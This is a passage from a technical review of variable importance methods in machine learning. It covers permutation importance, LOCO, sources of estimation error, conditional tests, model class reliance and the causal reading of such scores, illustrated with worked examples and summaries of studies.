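3. Shuffle the values of $X_j$ among the held-out cases, leaving the other variables and the outcomes in place.
4. Compute the average loss of the model's new predictions and subtract the baseline.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with B different shuffles and average the B differences.

The model stays the same throughout, so most of the computation goes into making predictions. With 50 variables and ten shuffles each, the model predicts the held-out cases 501 times.

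The score should be estimated on cases that are new to the model. The model $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ was trained on data in which $X_2$ happened to be correlated with the outcome, so shuffling $X_2$ in those data raises the squared error by 0.5. On new cases the score is 0, which is correct. Fisher and colleagues prove that an analyst can safely train and score on the same data if there are enough cases and the class of possible models is limited, but flexible models often don't meet this condition.

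A random shuffle leaves, on average, one case with its own value. This multiplies the expected score by 1 − 1/n, lowering it from 8 to 7.92 with 100 cases. Fisher and colleagues avoid this bias by giving each case the value of every other case in turn, which takes 999,000 predictions with 1,000 cases. They also offer a version in which the two halves of the data swap their values of $X_j$. It is also unbiased and needs only one new prediction per case, but it is less precise. In the running example with 1,000 cases, its estimates for $X_1$ have a standard deviation of 0.54, compared with 0.38 when using all pairs and 0.47 for a single random shuffle.

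### Three sources of error

An estimated score would change if the analyst shuffled again, held out other cases or trained the model again. The table shows how much each contributes to the error in the score for $X_1$ in the running example, with 1,000 held-out cases and a linear model trained on 1,000 others.

| Source of error | Standard deviation | What reduces it | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
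| Random shuffles | 0.28 with one shuffle, 0.09 with ten | more shuffles | repeating the shuffles |
| Choice of held-out cases | 0.38 | more held-out cases | bootstrap of the held-out cases |
| Training of the model | 0.23 | more training data | retraining on new or resampled data |

More shuffles affect only the first row. An analyst who runs a thousand shuffles and reports their spread will get a very narrow interval, but the estimate may still be off by 0.4 or more because of the other two sources.

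The bootstrap that Ghidini recommends covers the second row if the analyst resamples the held-out cases and keeps the model fixed. She sets the third row aside, arguing that analysts should deal with uncertainty about the model before they explain it. This makes sense for an auditor judging one particular model, but a biologist who wants to know which proteins are related to a disease also needs the third row, because a different sample of patients would have produced a different model.

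Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, divide the training error further. One part comes from the limits of the model type, another from the finite training sample, and a third from random choices during training, such as a neural network's initial weights. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed reveals only the third part, while retraining on resampled data reveals the second as well. Neither reveals the first part. For example, a linear model will miss the effect of $x_1x_2$ no matter how many times it is retrained.

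### Cutting a variable into bins

Scores that compare whole distributions need a different estimator. They require the distribution of the output given $X_j$, but if $X_j$ is continuous, usually no two cases have exactly the same value. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore cut the range of $X_j$ into K bins and treat the cases in a bin as if they shared one value. The estimate is

$$\hat\xi_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\, \zeta(\hat p, \hat p_k)$$

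where N is the number of cases, $N_k$ the number in bin k, $\hat p$ the share of each label in all the data, and $\hat p_k$ the share of each label in bin k. The separation measure ζ compares the two sets of shares.

The estimate is too low if there are too few bins. With a single bin, $\hat p_k$ equals $\hat p$ and every variable scores 0. In the earlier example, where the label is 1 if $X_1 + X_2$ is at least 1, the true score of $X_1$ on the 2-norm is 0.167. With two bins, the estimate would be 0.125 even with unlimited data, because each bin mixes cases with quite different values of $X_1$.

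Too many bins make the estimate too high. If every bin contains one case, each bin has a single label, and the estimated 1-norm score is 1 for every variable, including irrelevant ones and $X_1$, whose true score is 0.5. Borgonovo and colleagues tried different numbers of bins on this example with 10,000 cases. The estimates were stable for 20 to 900 bins, too low below this range and too high above it. The paper cites earlier work by Strong and Oakley that found a similar stable range and recommends choosing the number of bins K from within it.

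Scoring two variables as a group is harder because the cases are spread over more cells. With 10,000 cases, cutting one variable into 25 bins leaves 400 cases per bin, but cutting both into 25 bins leaves only 16 cases in each of 625 cells. If the label is 1 in half of all cases, chance differences between bins or cells give an irrelevant variable a 1-norm score of about 0.04 and an irrelevant pair a score of about 0.20.

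A bootstrap can reduce this bias. Resampling adds random variation to that already in the sample, so the average bootstrap score of the irrelevant pair would be about 0.28. This exceeds the original estimate of 0.20 by 0.08, which is the bootstrap's estimate of the bias. Subtracting it from the original estimate leaves 0.12, so the correction removes only part of the bias. The formula that Borgonovo and colleagues print reverses the two terms and would raise the estimate to 0.36.

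In an application to wine quality, they drew 2,500 bootstrap samples and found the intervals narrow enough to trust the ranking. These intervals measure how much an estimate varies, but not whether the number of bins has shifted it. With far too many bins, an irrelevant variable can have a narrow interval around a clearly positive score.

### Confidence intervals and the problem at zero

The central limit theorem can give confidence intervals if the estimates follow a bell curve in large samples, as Ghidini hopes. Fisher and colleagues had already shown that they do for permutation importance with a fixed model. Their all-pairs estimator is a U-statistic, a kind of average over pairs of cases, and statisticians proved a central limit theorem for U-statistics in 1948. In the running example with 1,000 cases, an estimate of 8 has a 95% interval from about 7.3 to 8.7.

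The theorem fails for many scores when the true value is 0, which is the value an analyst wants to test. For example, in a linear model with independent variables of variance 1, the mean squared change in the prediction after shuffling a variable's values is $2\hat b^2$, where $\hat b$ is the variable's learned coefficient. With 1,000 training cases and noise of variance 1, $\hat b$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the true coefficient is 1, the distribution of the score is also close to a bell curve, centred near 2. If the true coefficient is 0, the score can't be negative, and its distribution is concentrated just above 0 with a long tail to the right.

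An interval for such a score will therefore mislead anyone who uses it to test whether a variable matters to the outcome, because it estimates only how much the trained model relies on that variable. The learned coefficient is almost never exactly 0, so the model's score is positive, and with enough held-out cases the interval will exclude 0 for every variable the model uses, including any that don't matter to the outcome.

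LOCO, the rise in loss from retraining without a variable, has a related problem. If the variable is irrelevant, the two trained models become more alike as the data grow, so the difference between their losses on each case shrinks towards 0, and so does its variance. A test that divides the average difference by its standard error can then no longer rely on the normal distribution.

Even when the true score is away from 0, the interval can be in the wrong place. Williamson and colleagues proved in 2023 that the bell curve holds for scores such as LOCO if the model's typical distance from the ideal predictions shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. This means that 16 times as much data must more than halve the distance. Otherwise the model's error may shift the estimate by more than the width of the interval. Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible models meet this condition. They cite results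 that neural networks with d inputs typically improve more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. With 20 inputs, halving the distance would take more than four million times as much data. They add that the rate may be better if the data have a simpler hidden structure, but still consider the condition unlikely to hold.

### False positives from shuffling

If the variables are correlated, shuffling can also make an irrelevant one look significant. Suppose the outcome is $X_1 + \varepsilon$ and the fitted model is $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where $X_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$. The model's coefficient for $X_1$ is too small, and $X_2$ partly makes up for this. Shuffling $X_2$ therefore raises the expected squared error by 0.012. With 5,000 held-out cases, this is about three standard errors above 0, so $X_2$ would usually be significant in a test. Conditional resampling gives $X_2$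 a score of 0.

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, proved for linear models in general that, with a fixed training set, the shuffling score of an irrelevant but correlated variable doesn't approach 0, however many test cases there are. They also simulated 300 cases with 100 variables in ten blocks, where all variables in a block were equally correlated with each other. Only five variables, each from a different block, affected the outcome. They trained neural networks and tested each variable at the 5% level, once with shuffling and once with conditional resampling.

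When the correlation was high, shuffling gave significant p-values to too many irrelevant variables, while the conditional version kept the rate to 5%. The same happened with five other kinds of data, which had 50 variables, a correlation of 0.8, and between 100 and 1,000 cases. In the first simulation, the two methods were still about equally good at ranking the relevant variables above the irrelevant ones. The shuffling scores were therefore useful for ordering the variables, but their p-values were not a reliable way to decide where in that order the relevant ones ended.

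Reyero Lobo and colleagues warn against the common practice of avoiding this question by keeping the highest-ranked variables. Someone who keeps the top ten in the simulation above will always include at least five irrelevant variables, and won't be able to tell from the ranking.

Chamma and colleagues also predicted the age of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, from brain scans and social variables. Of the 66 brain measurements that were significant with shuffling, 16 were not significant with the conditional version. Nobody knows which result is correct for these 16, but shuffling is expected to err when variables are correlated, as many brain measurements are.

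### Valid tests and their cost

Williamson and colleagues solve LOCO's problem at zero importance by splitting the data once more. They compute the average loss of the full model on one half of the test cases and that of the model without $X_j$ on the other. The two averages are then independent, so the variance of their difference no longer vanishes when the models agree.

Evaluating the two models on separate halves of the test cases greatly reduces power, the probability of detecting a variable that matters. Suppose a variable has a true LOCO score of 0.05, the noise has variance 1, both models are ideal, and there are 1,000 test cases. Comparing the two models' losses case by case cancels most of the noise, and a test at the 5% level detects the variable about 97% of the time. With separate halves, none of the noise cancels, and the test detects the variable only about 14% of the time.

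In 2021, Watson and Wright instead kept one model and replaced $X_j$ with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same relation to the other variables. Their paired test compares the two losses for each case and checks whether the loss rises on average. This avoids the problem at zero. If the model has learned a small coefficient for an irrelevant variable, the average change in loss and its standard deviation are both roughly proportional to that coefficient, so it cancels in their ratio. The conditional test of Chamma and colleagues works on the same principle. The weak point is the copy, since a poor sampler can produce false positives.

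Candès and colleagues proposed a randomisation test that does not need the bell curve. It draws, say, 99 conditional copies of $X_j$, computes a measure of association with the outcome for the real variable and for each copy, and ranks the results. If the real variable scores higher than all 99 copies, the p-value is 0.01. The test is valid for any sample size and any model, provided the conditional distribution is correct. But if the measure requires training a model, testing 50 variables with 99 copies each takes 4,950 extra training runs. Correcting for the number of variables would require p-values of 0.001, and so at least 999 copies of each variable. Later versions avoid most of this computation by first "distilling" the information in the other variables.

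Chamma and colleagues compared these approaches on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 50 variables. The table summarises most of their results.

| Method | Reliably keeps to 5% false positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, neural network | no | high |
| Conditional shuffling, neural network | yes | high |
| Conditional shuffling, random forest | yes | low |
| Conditional importance for forests (Strobl and colleagues) | no | high |
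| Knockoff copies (Watson and Wright) | yes | low |
| Retraining without the variable (LOCO) | yes | low |
| Distilled randomisation test | yes | high only without interactions |

Chamma and colleagues developed the one method with both advantages, and they also designed the simulations. The second and third rows use the same test with different models, and the test had high power only with the neural network. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of test. Conditional tests can't detect a variable that another one duplicates, so Chamma and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand or testing variables in groups.

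### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining can change a score even when it changes the accuracy only slightly. Suppose the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the running example is 0.9 instead of 0.6. The true relation $2x_1 + x_2$ has an expected squared error of 1 and shuffling scores of 8 and 2. The model $1.3x_1 + 1.7x_2$ has an expected squared error of 1.098, so a lender might well consider it good enough. But its scores are 3.6 for $X_1$ and 5.5 for $X_2$, which reverses the ranking.

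Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues therefore report a range instead of a single score. They choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a tolerance, such as 10% above the loss of a reference model. A variable's model class reliance is the range from its lowest to its highest score among all models in the class whose loss is within the tolerance. They use the ratio of losses as the score, but the method also works with the difference. The table gives the ranges for linear models in the running example with a tolerance of 10%.

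| Correlation | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.9 to 10.4 | 1.0 to 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 to 14.3 | 0.2 to 5.6 |

At a correlation of 0.6, every good linear model relies more on $X_1$ than on $X_2$, but at 0.9 the two variables' ranges of reliance overlap. If the upper end of a range is low, one can drop the variable from any good model with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model relies heavily on the variable.

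The range depends on the model class and the tolerance, and finding it requires searching through all models within the tolerance. Fisher and colleagues show how to do this for linear models and for kernel methods, which base their predictions on a case's similarity to reference cases, but it remains an open problem for neural networks. Their finite-sample guarantees give intervals too wide for practical use, so they rely on a bootstrap instead.

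They developed the method to study COMPAS, an algorithm for predicting reoffending that its owner does not let outsiders query. Its risk scores had been published, so they searched a broad class of kernel models for all those that predicted the scores well, and asked how much these models relied on race and sex. One such model, described earlier, relied far less on race and sex than on age, prior offences and the type of charge. From the ranges across all the good models, they concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the COMPAS score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

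### Averaging models before scoring them

Someone who wants to know a variable's importance in the population, rather than in a set of models, needs one good estimate. Paillard and colleagues recommend training several models, averaging their predictions and scoring the variable in the combined model, instead of scoring it in each model and averaging the scores.

The two procedures differ because losses are not linear. Suppose that two models predict the same case, one 1 unit too high and the other 1 unit too low. Each has an excess squared error of 1, so the average excess is also 1. The average of the two predictions is exactly right and has no excess at all. LOCO compares the losses of two separately trained models, each with its own excess, and these rarely cancel. For squared error, Paillard and colleagues find that scoring the combined model multiplies the main part of LOCO's error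 by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}$$

where B is the number of models and ρ the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. With more models it approaches 0.5, so it helps more to make the models different than to add further ones. An error that all the models share remains.

They tested this on three standard functions, including the Ishigami function, with 20 variables, 512 cases and 100 repetitions. In all three, scoring the combined neural network gave more accurate LOCO scores and separated relevant from irrelevant variables better than averaging the scores did. Averaging the scores sometimes reduced their variance more, but left them biased. For permutation importance and conditional resampling, the two approaches gave similar results, because the same model makes the predictions before and after the perturbation and most of its excess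 loss cancels. Paillard and colleagues think that using single models also explains LOCO's poor results in earlier comparisons.

Ten models predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. Combined, the models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% individually. Both procedures found well-known proteins such as leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. Two proteins related to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, stood out clearly only in the combined model. Their known role in obesity makes this result plausible, but the error bars show only the spread across five overlapping training sets, so they are not a significance test.

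### Importance scores from tabular foundation models

If the model's error is the main source of error in a score, better models should give better scores. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested this in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. Tabular foundation models are a new type of neural network, trained in advance on a large number of tables. Such a model takes a new table of labelled cases as context, much as a language model takes a prompt, and predicts further cases without training on that table. On many small and medium-sized tables, these models predict as well as carefully tuned boosted trees or better.

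The study compared two of them, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree programs and the elastic net, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients. Its 48 scenarios combined 200 or 1,000 training cases, 10 or 50 variables, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of variables, and four types of outcome: linear, with thresholds, nonlinear, and made up only of products of variables. The study repeated each scenario 50 times, with 2,000 new cases for evaluation. Of every ten variables, six were irrelevant and one was a proxy, which did not affect the outcome but could be correlated with a variable that did.

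Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimated the first-order index by training a model on one variable alone, the total index by LOCO, and the Shapley value by conditional SAGE. They generated the outcomes from their own formulas, so they could calculate all the true values. The table shows some of the averages. "Found" is the share of truly important variables among those ranked highest, and the error is in each variable's estimated share of the total score.

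| Target and outcome | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index, nonlinear | found | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 |
| First-order index, nonlinear | error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 |
| Total index, products only | error | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 |
| Shapley value, nonlinear | rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 |

The foundation models had a clear lead for the first-order index, a smaller one for the total index, and almost none for the Shapley value, which the study estimated only with ten variables. They did worse than the boosted trees in one of the hardest scenarios, which had 1,000 cases, 50 variables, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made up of products. There, LOCO found 67% of the important variables with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, compared with an average of 75% with the boosted trees. The elastic net did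 well when the outcome was linear or had thresholds, but found only 37% of the important variables when the outcome was made up of products.

The largest lead may be partly an artefact of tuning. To save computing time, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees once on all the variables and kept the same settings, including the number of trees, for the single-variable models. With those settings, a single-variable model can easily overfit. For the outcomes made up of products, every variable has a first-order index of 0, but the absolute values of the boosted trees' estimates added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 times for TabPFN-3. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning could change the comparison.

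More accurate predictions did not always mean better importance scores. For outcomes made up of products, both foundation models predicted much better than the boosted trees on average, but they also missed more of the important variables in the scenario above. The study measured only how far the estimates were from the true values, not whether confidence intervals or p-values based on these models would be reliable.

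## Whether the score describes the model, the data or causes

A lender may want to know whether its model uses income, whether income helps to predict repayment, and whether a higher income would make people more likely to repay. Analysts use the same scores to answer all three questions, but the answers can differ.

| Variable | Model uses it | Adds information about repayment | Changing it would change repayment |
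|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood, picked up by coincidence | yes | no | no |
| Calls from debt collectors | yes | yes | no |
| Education, acting only through income | no | no | yes |

Calls from debt collectors are a sign that an applicant is already in financial trouble, but blocking the calls would not help the applicant repay. Education may improve repayment by raising income, but a good model that already uses income can predict repayment well without education.

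Shuffling an input and rerunning the model is an experiment on the model, so it shows what the model uses and requires no assumptions about the world. Concluding that the variable also helps to predict the outcome requires assuming that the model is close to the best possible predictor. Conclusions about causes also require assuming that the model includes the right other variables.

Even "helps to predict" has several meanings. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may ask whether a marker is related to the disease on its own, whether it adds anything to all the other markers, or whether a particular group of markers could replace it. The first two questions can have different answers. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when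 exactly one lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps to predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. Conversely, a noisy copy of a useful variable helps to predict the outcome on its own but adds nothing once the original is known.

### Comparing the data with the predictions

Borgonovo and colleagues designed the Xi-method to check whether a model's predictions depend on the variables in the same way as the true outcomes do. They compute a separation score twice on the test data, once with the true labels and once with the model's predicted labels. The score measures how informative each variable is on its own. The first set of scores does not require a model.

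They then compare the two sets by average difference or by rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets put the variables in the same order. If a model predicts well but the two sets are far apart, they conclude that the model has not picked up the relationships in the data. They give no general rule for deciding when the sets are too far apart.

Borgonovo and colleagues' first test used 4,898 wines, each with eleven chemical properties and a quality grade. A random forest predicted the grade correctly for 66% of the test wines and was within one grade for about 90%. They cut each property into ten bins and used the 1-norm. They also computed permutation importance and a score based on the splits in the forest's trees.

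| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Association with true grades and with predicted grades | 0.955 |
| Permutation importance and association with true grades | 0.791 |
| Permutation importance and association with predicted grades | 0.709 |
| Tree splits and association with true grades | 0.809 |
| Tree splits and association with predicted grades | 0.709 |

Every method ranked alcohol first. Density was among the top three on both association scores but much lower on permutation importance. This may be because a wine's density depends partly on its alcohol content, so the forest can get much of the information in density from alcohol.

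The second test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each of the 784 pixels was a variable. For a neural network with 94% accuracy, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.997. The highest-scoring pixels lay around the garment rather than at the exact centre of the picture, and for trousers they marked the gap between the legs.

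In a third test, a simple classifier used the frequencies of about 8,300 words to predict which of eight sacred texts an excerpt came from. It was right 65% of the time, and the rank correlation was 0.923. Permutation importance was 0 for every word. Most words are absent from most excerpts, so shuffling a word's frequencies usually replaces a zero with another zero. The association scores still ranked the words, with "tao" first for the Tao Te Ching.

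High agreement means the predictions vary with each variable much as the true labels do. For Fashion-MNIST, the predicted and true labels were identical for 94% of the pictures, so the scores had little room to differ. The wine result is more informative, since a third of the predicted grades were wrong.

Agreement does not show that the model uses a variable. An unused variable that is correlated with a used one, like $X_2$ in the earlier model $2x_1$, has a positive score in both sets. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that two highly correlated variables get similar scores even if the outcome depends on only one of them. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so many of the pixels with high scores could have no effect on the network's output.

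Agreement between a variable's scores on the true labels and on the model's predictions also does not show that the model is accurate. In the example with two coins, each coin scores 0 on the true labels, on the predictions of a perfect model, and on the predictions of a model that guesses at random.

Conversely, the two sets can differ even for the best possible classifier. Suppose A and B are independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no. The probability of label 1 is 0.5, plus or minus 0.2 depending on A, and plus or minus 0.1 depending on B. The best classifier predicts 1 whenever A is yes, and is right 70% of the time.

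| Variable | 1-norm score on true labels | 1-norm score on predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 |

B matters to the outcome but never enough to change the predicted label. Similarly, in the wine data, the forest predicted grade 4 only 12 times, so every property scored close to 0 for that grade. Drawing each label at random from the model's predicted probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, would avoid this problem.

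### Whether shuffling can detect added information

Permutation importance starts from a model that has all the variables, so it is not designed to measure how informative a variable is on its own. Ewald and colleagues argue that it also can't show whether a variable adds information to the others.

They give a counterexample in which $X_1$ is unrelated to the outcome, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is $x_1 - x_2$. The model always predicts 0 for real cases, which is the best possible prediction if the outcome has mean 0. If the outcome and inputs each have variance 1, the model's expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises this error to 3, so $X_1$ gets a score of 2 even though it is irrelevant to the outcome.

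They first show that no score can reveal both whether a variable is informative on its own and whether it adds information to the others, since either can be true without the other. They then prove that a variable with a non-zero shuffling score is associated with the outcome on its own, provided that it is independent of the other inputs once the outcome is known. They conclude that shuffling is suitable for assessing whether a variable is informative on its own, but not whether it adds information to the others.

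Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their argument rests on the minimal axiom, which they require of any importance score:

$$\psi(X_j) = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X_j \text{ is independent of } Y \text{ given } X_{-j}$$

Here ψ is the score and $X_{-j}$ the other variables. A variable that satisfies the condition on the right is a null variable. The axiom does not restrict how large the scores of non-null variables are, so people who disagree about what importance means can still accept it.

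The score in the axiom belongs to the best possible predictor, not to any particular trained model. For squared error, the proof that shuffling satisfies the axiom goes roughly as follows:

1. If $X_j$ is a null variable, the best prediction from all the variables is the same as the best prediction without $X_j$. Replacing $X_j$ therefore changes nothing, and the score is 0.
2. If the best prediction does depend on $X_j$, the real value and an independent replacement sometimes lead to different predictions. The score is the mean squared change in the prediction, so it is positive.
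3. If the outcome equals the best prediction plus noise that is unrelated to the inputs, a variable that does not affect the prediction adds no information of any kind.

The assumption about noise in the third step rules out the earlier example of a variable that affects only the spread of the outcome. Ewald and colleagues devised that example to show that a score of 0 does not prove independence. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept the example but consider their assumption standard.

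They also object to linking shuffling to a variable's association with the outcome on its own. In the two-coin example, each coin has a positive shuffling score although it is uninformative alone. A null variable correlated with a useful one has a score of 0 although it is informative alone. In both cases, the score is wrong about whether the variable is informative alone but right about whether it adds information to the other variables.

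A simulation by Ewald and colleagues supports this reply more than they acknowledge. It had five variables and the outcome

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + \varepsilon$$

where $X_4$ was a slightly noisy copy of $X_3$, and $X_2$ was an almost exact copy of $X_1$. With a random forest, shuffling identified $X_4$ and $X_5$ as relevant but not $X_3$. Ewald and colleagues count this as a miss, because $X_3$ is associated with the outcome. But $X_3$ adds nothing once $X_4$ is known, so 0 is the right answer to the question about added information.

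They state that only $X_5$ adds information to the other variables, but $X_4$ also adds a little, because $X_3$ does not determine it completely. The total index is about 0.02 for $X_4$ and about 2 for $X_5$. The forest's shuffling scores therefore identified exactly the variables that add information. They were much less useful for judging how much each one adds, since the exact shuffling scores of $X_4$ and $X_5$ are both about 4.

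The same simulation shows the weakness of the reply. A linear model trained on 7,000 cases contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which nearly cancels on real cases. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the cancellation, and this alone raises the expected squared error by about 0.26, even though $X_1$ is irrelevant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this a problem with estimation, not with the score's definition. They also say the set-up violates their assumption that no variable is an exact function of the others.

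However, $X_2$ was not quite an exact copy, so the two coefficients would approach 0 as the number of cases grew. With 7,000 cases, their standard error is about 1.2, so values like 0.36 are unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million cases, so a guarantee that holds only in the limit is of little use to an analyst with such data.

The assumption about exact copies also misses some cases. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ always lie within 0.1 of each other, but neither determines the other. A model could then return anything for pairs further apart and still be the best predictor for every real case. Shuffling produces such pairs, so it could give a null variable a positive score. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* rules this out by explicitly assuming that shuffling produces only combinations that are possible in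 the real data. It proves, for squared error, that shuffling a variable leaves the expected loss unchanged exactly when the expected outcome given the other variables does not depend on that variable.

For trained models, it matters how quickly they learn to ignore null variables. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested linear models, forests, neural networks and several other types on simulated data with correlations of up to 0.9. The shuffling scores of null variables were generally negligible. In some settings with high correlations, null variables had small positive scores in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, but these were far below the scores of relevant variables.

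Even small positive scores can cause the false positives described earlier, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues write that they know of no fully valid test based on shuffling. Ewald and colleagues are therefore right that a positive shuffling score from a particular trained model does not prove that a variable adds information. But they are wrong to tie shuffling to association on its own, because shuffling scores of zero correspond to null variables when the model is good.

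### Bicycle rentals and the variable "year"

Both sides also used data on daily bicycle rentals. Ewald and colleagues' data covered 731 days and 12 variables, including the weather, the season and the day of the week. Their random forest explained 90% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling and LOCO ranked the variables differently.

Ewald and colleagues concluded from the LOCO scores that weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday add information. They suspected that the variables ranked highest by shuffling mostly share information with other variables, or may not be associated with rentals.

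However, their data also contained the number of days since the start of 2011. This number determines the year, month, season and weekday, so none of these calendar variables can add information. Their positive LOCO scores probably arise because a forest can't easily extract the weekday from a number such as 412. If so, the scores describe which variables the learning algorithm can use easily, not what information the data contain.

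Reyero Lobo and colleagues used the same rental data and focused on the year. For all four kinds of model they tried, shuffling and the methods that estimate the total index gave the year a score close to 0, but conditional SAGE and the methods that score each variable alone did not. Contrary to what Ewald and colleagues had suggested, Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the year is unimportant and that shuffling correctly filtered it out.

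The meaning of this result depends on whether they kept the day count as an input, which they do not specify in their description of the data. If they did, the year is a null variable by construction, because it is an exact function of the day count. The score of 0 is then correct, but it shows only that the year is redundant, not that rentals were similar in both years. The data would also violate the paper's assumption that no variable is an exact function of the others.

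If they removed the day count, a score of 0 for the year would be surprising. Ewald and colleagues found the day count among the six most important variables with both of their methods, which suggests that rentals changed over time. Without the day count, the year would be the main record of that change. The earlier analysis of hourly rentals by Hooker and colleagues also suggested that discarding the year could do harm. It therefore seems more likely that the day count, or something equivalent, remained in the data.

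Reyero Lobo and colleagues concede in an appendix that the year may be important after all. Their test with an artificial null variable, which had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real variables, is better evidence. Shuffling gave this variable a score of 0. LOCO satisfies the minimal axiom in theory, but its scores varied so much between runs that they were often not 0.

### From prediction to cause

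A variable can add information about the outcome without causing it. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2023), in *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and it's Estimator*, distinguish a variable's contribution to accuracy from its causal importance, an idea they trace to Zhao and Hastie, among others. Causal importance concerns how the outcome changes when someone changes the variable's value and keeps the other variables fixed.

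For a treatment that people either receive (X = 1) or don't (X = 0), Fisher and colleagues had shown that permutation importance can measure such effects. Let Z stand for a person's other characteristics and τ(Z) for the average effect of the treatment on people with those characteristics. If f is the true expected outcome given X and Z, the score under squared error is

$$I_f(X) = \mathrm{Var}(X)\Big( E\big[\tau(Z)^2 \mid X = 1\big] + E\big[\tau(Z)^2 \mid X = 0\big] \Big)$$

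The formula follows from counting the cases that shuffling changes. If a share p of people receive the treatment, shuffling gives a treated person the value 0 with probability 1 − p, which changes the prediction by τ(Z). It gives an untreated person the value 1 with probability p. Each kind of change therefore occurs with probability p(1 − p), which is the variance of X.

| Share treated | Effect of the treatment | Average effect | Score |
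|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2 for everyone | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | +2 for half of each group, −2 for the rest | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | +2 for everyone | 2 | 0.72 |

In the second row, the treatment helps some people and harms others, and Z shows who belongs to which group. The average effect is 0, but the score still shows that the treatment matters. Khan and colleagues consider this an advantage. However, the score doesn't show whether a treatment helps or harms, and as the third row shows, the score is lower for a rare treatment even if the effect is the same.

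Khan and colleagues extend the result to treatments with several levels and to continuous treatments. For a continuous variable, the score is the expected squared effect of replacing one person's value with another's. In the running example, with $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, the shuffling score of 8 for $X_1$ is that expected squared effect if the equation describes causes and not just a pattern in the data.

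The causal reading depends on assumptions that no score can check:

- The function f is the true expected outcome, so a trained model has to be close to it.
- People with any given characteristics Z have some chance of receiving each treatment. Khan and colleagues call this positivity. Without it, the formula compares people with others who do not exist.
- Among people with the same Z, who receives the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it. This is called ignorability.

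A randomised trial satisfies the last two conditions by design, but in other data they may fail. Suppose smoking stains people's fingers and damages their lungs, but the data don't include smoking. Let smoking U have variance 1, the stains be U plus independent noise of variance 1, and the damage be 2U plus noise. The best prediction of the damage from the stains alone has a coefficient of 1, and the stains have a variance of 2, so their shuffling score is 4, even though removing the stains would not change the damage. If the data included smoking, the stains would correctly score 0.

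Adding variables can also hide a cause. Suppose $X_1$ affects the outcome Y only through another variable M, where M equals $X_1$ plus noise and Y equals 2M plus noise. If the model includes M, $X_1$ adds no information and its score is 0, yet raising $X_1$ by one unit would raise Y by two. If the analyst leaves M out, the best model is $2x_1$, and the shuffling score of $X_1$ is 8, which is the correct mean squared effect of $X_1$.

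A score that satisfies the minimal axiom must therefore give 0 to some real causes. An analyst looking for causes has to include variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome, such as smoking, and leave out those through which the treatment works, such as M. The data alone usually can't show which is which, so the analyst needs to know something about the mechanism.

### People as black boxes

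Judges, doctors and admissions officers also turn information about a case into a decision, and they can't always explain how. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* applies permutation importance to them. Because researchers can't rerun a judge's past decisions with a different defendant, the method first trains a model to predict the decisions from the recorded facts. It then replaces one fact with its value from another case and measures the expected loss. The paper calls this loss r, the judge's reliance on the fact, and compares it with b, the expected loss when nothing is replaced.

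Suppose a judge releases 70% of women and 50% of men in otherwise identical cases, and half of the defendants are women. Under squared error, the baseline error b is 0.23. Replacing a defendant's gender with that of a random other defendant changes it half of the time. Each change shifts the prediction by 0.2, so the replacement adds 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 to the average error. The reliance r is therefore 0.25, which is only slightly above the baseline even though the release rates differ by 20 percentage points.

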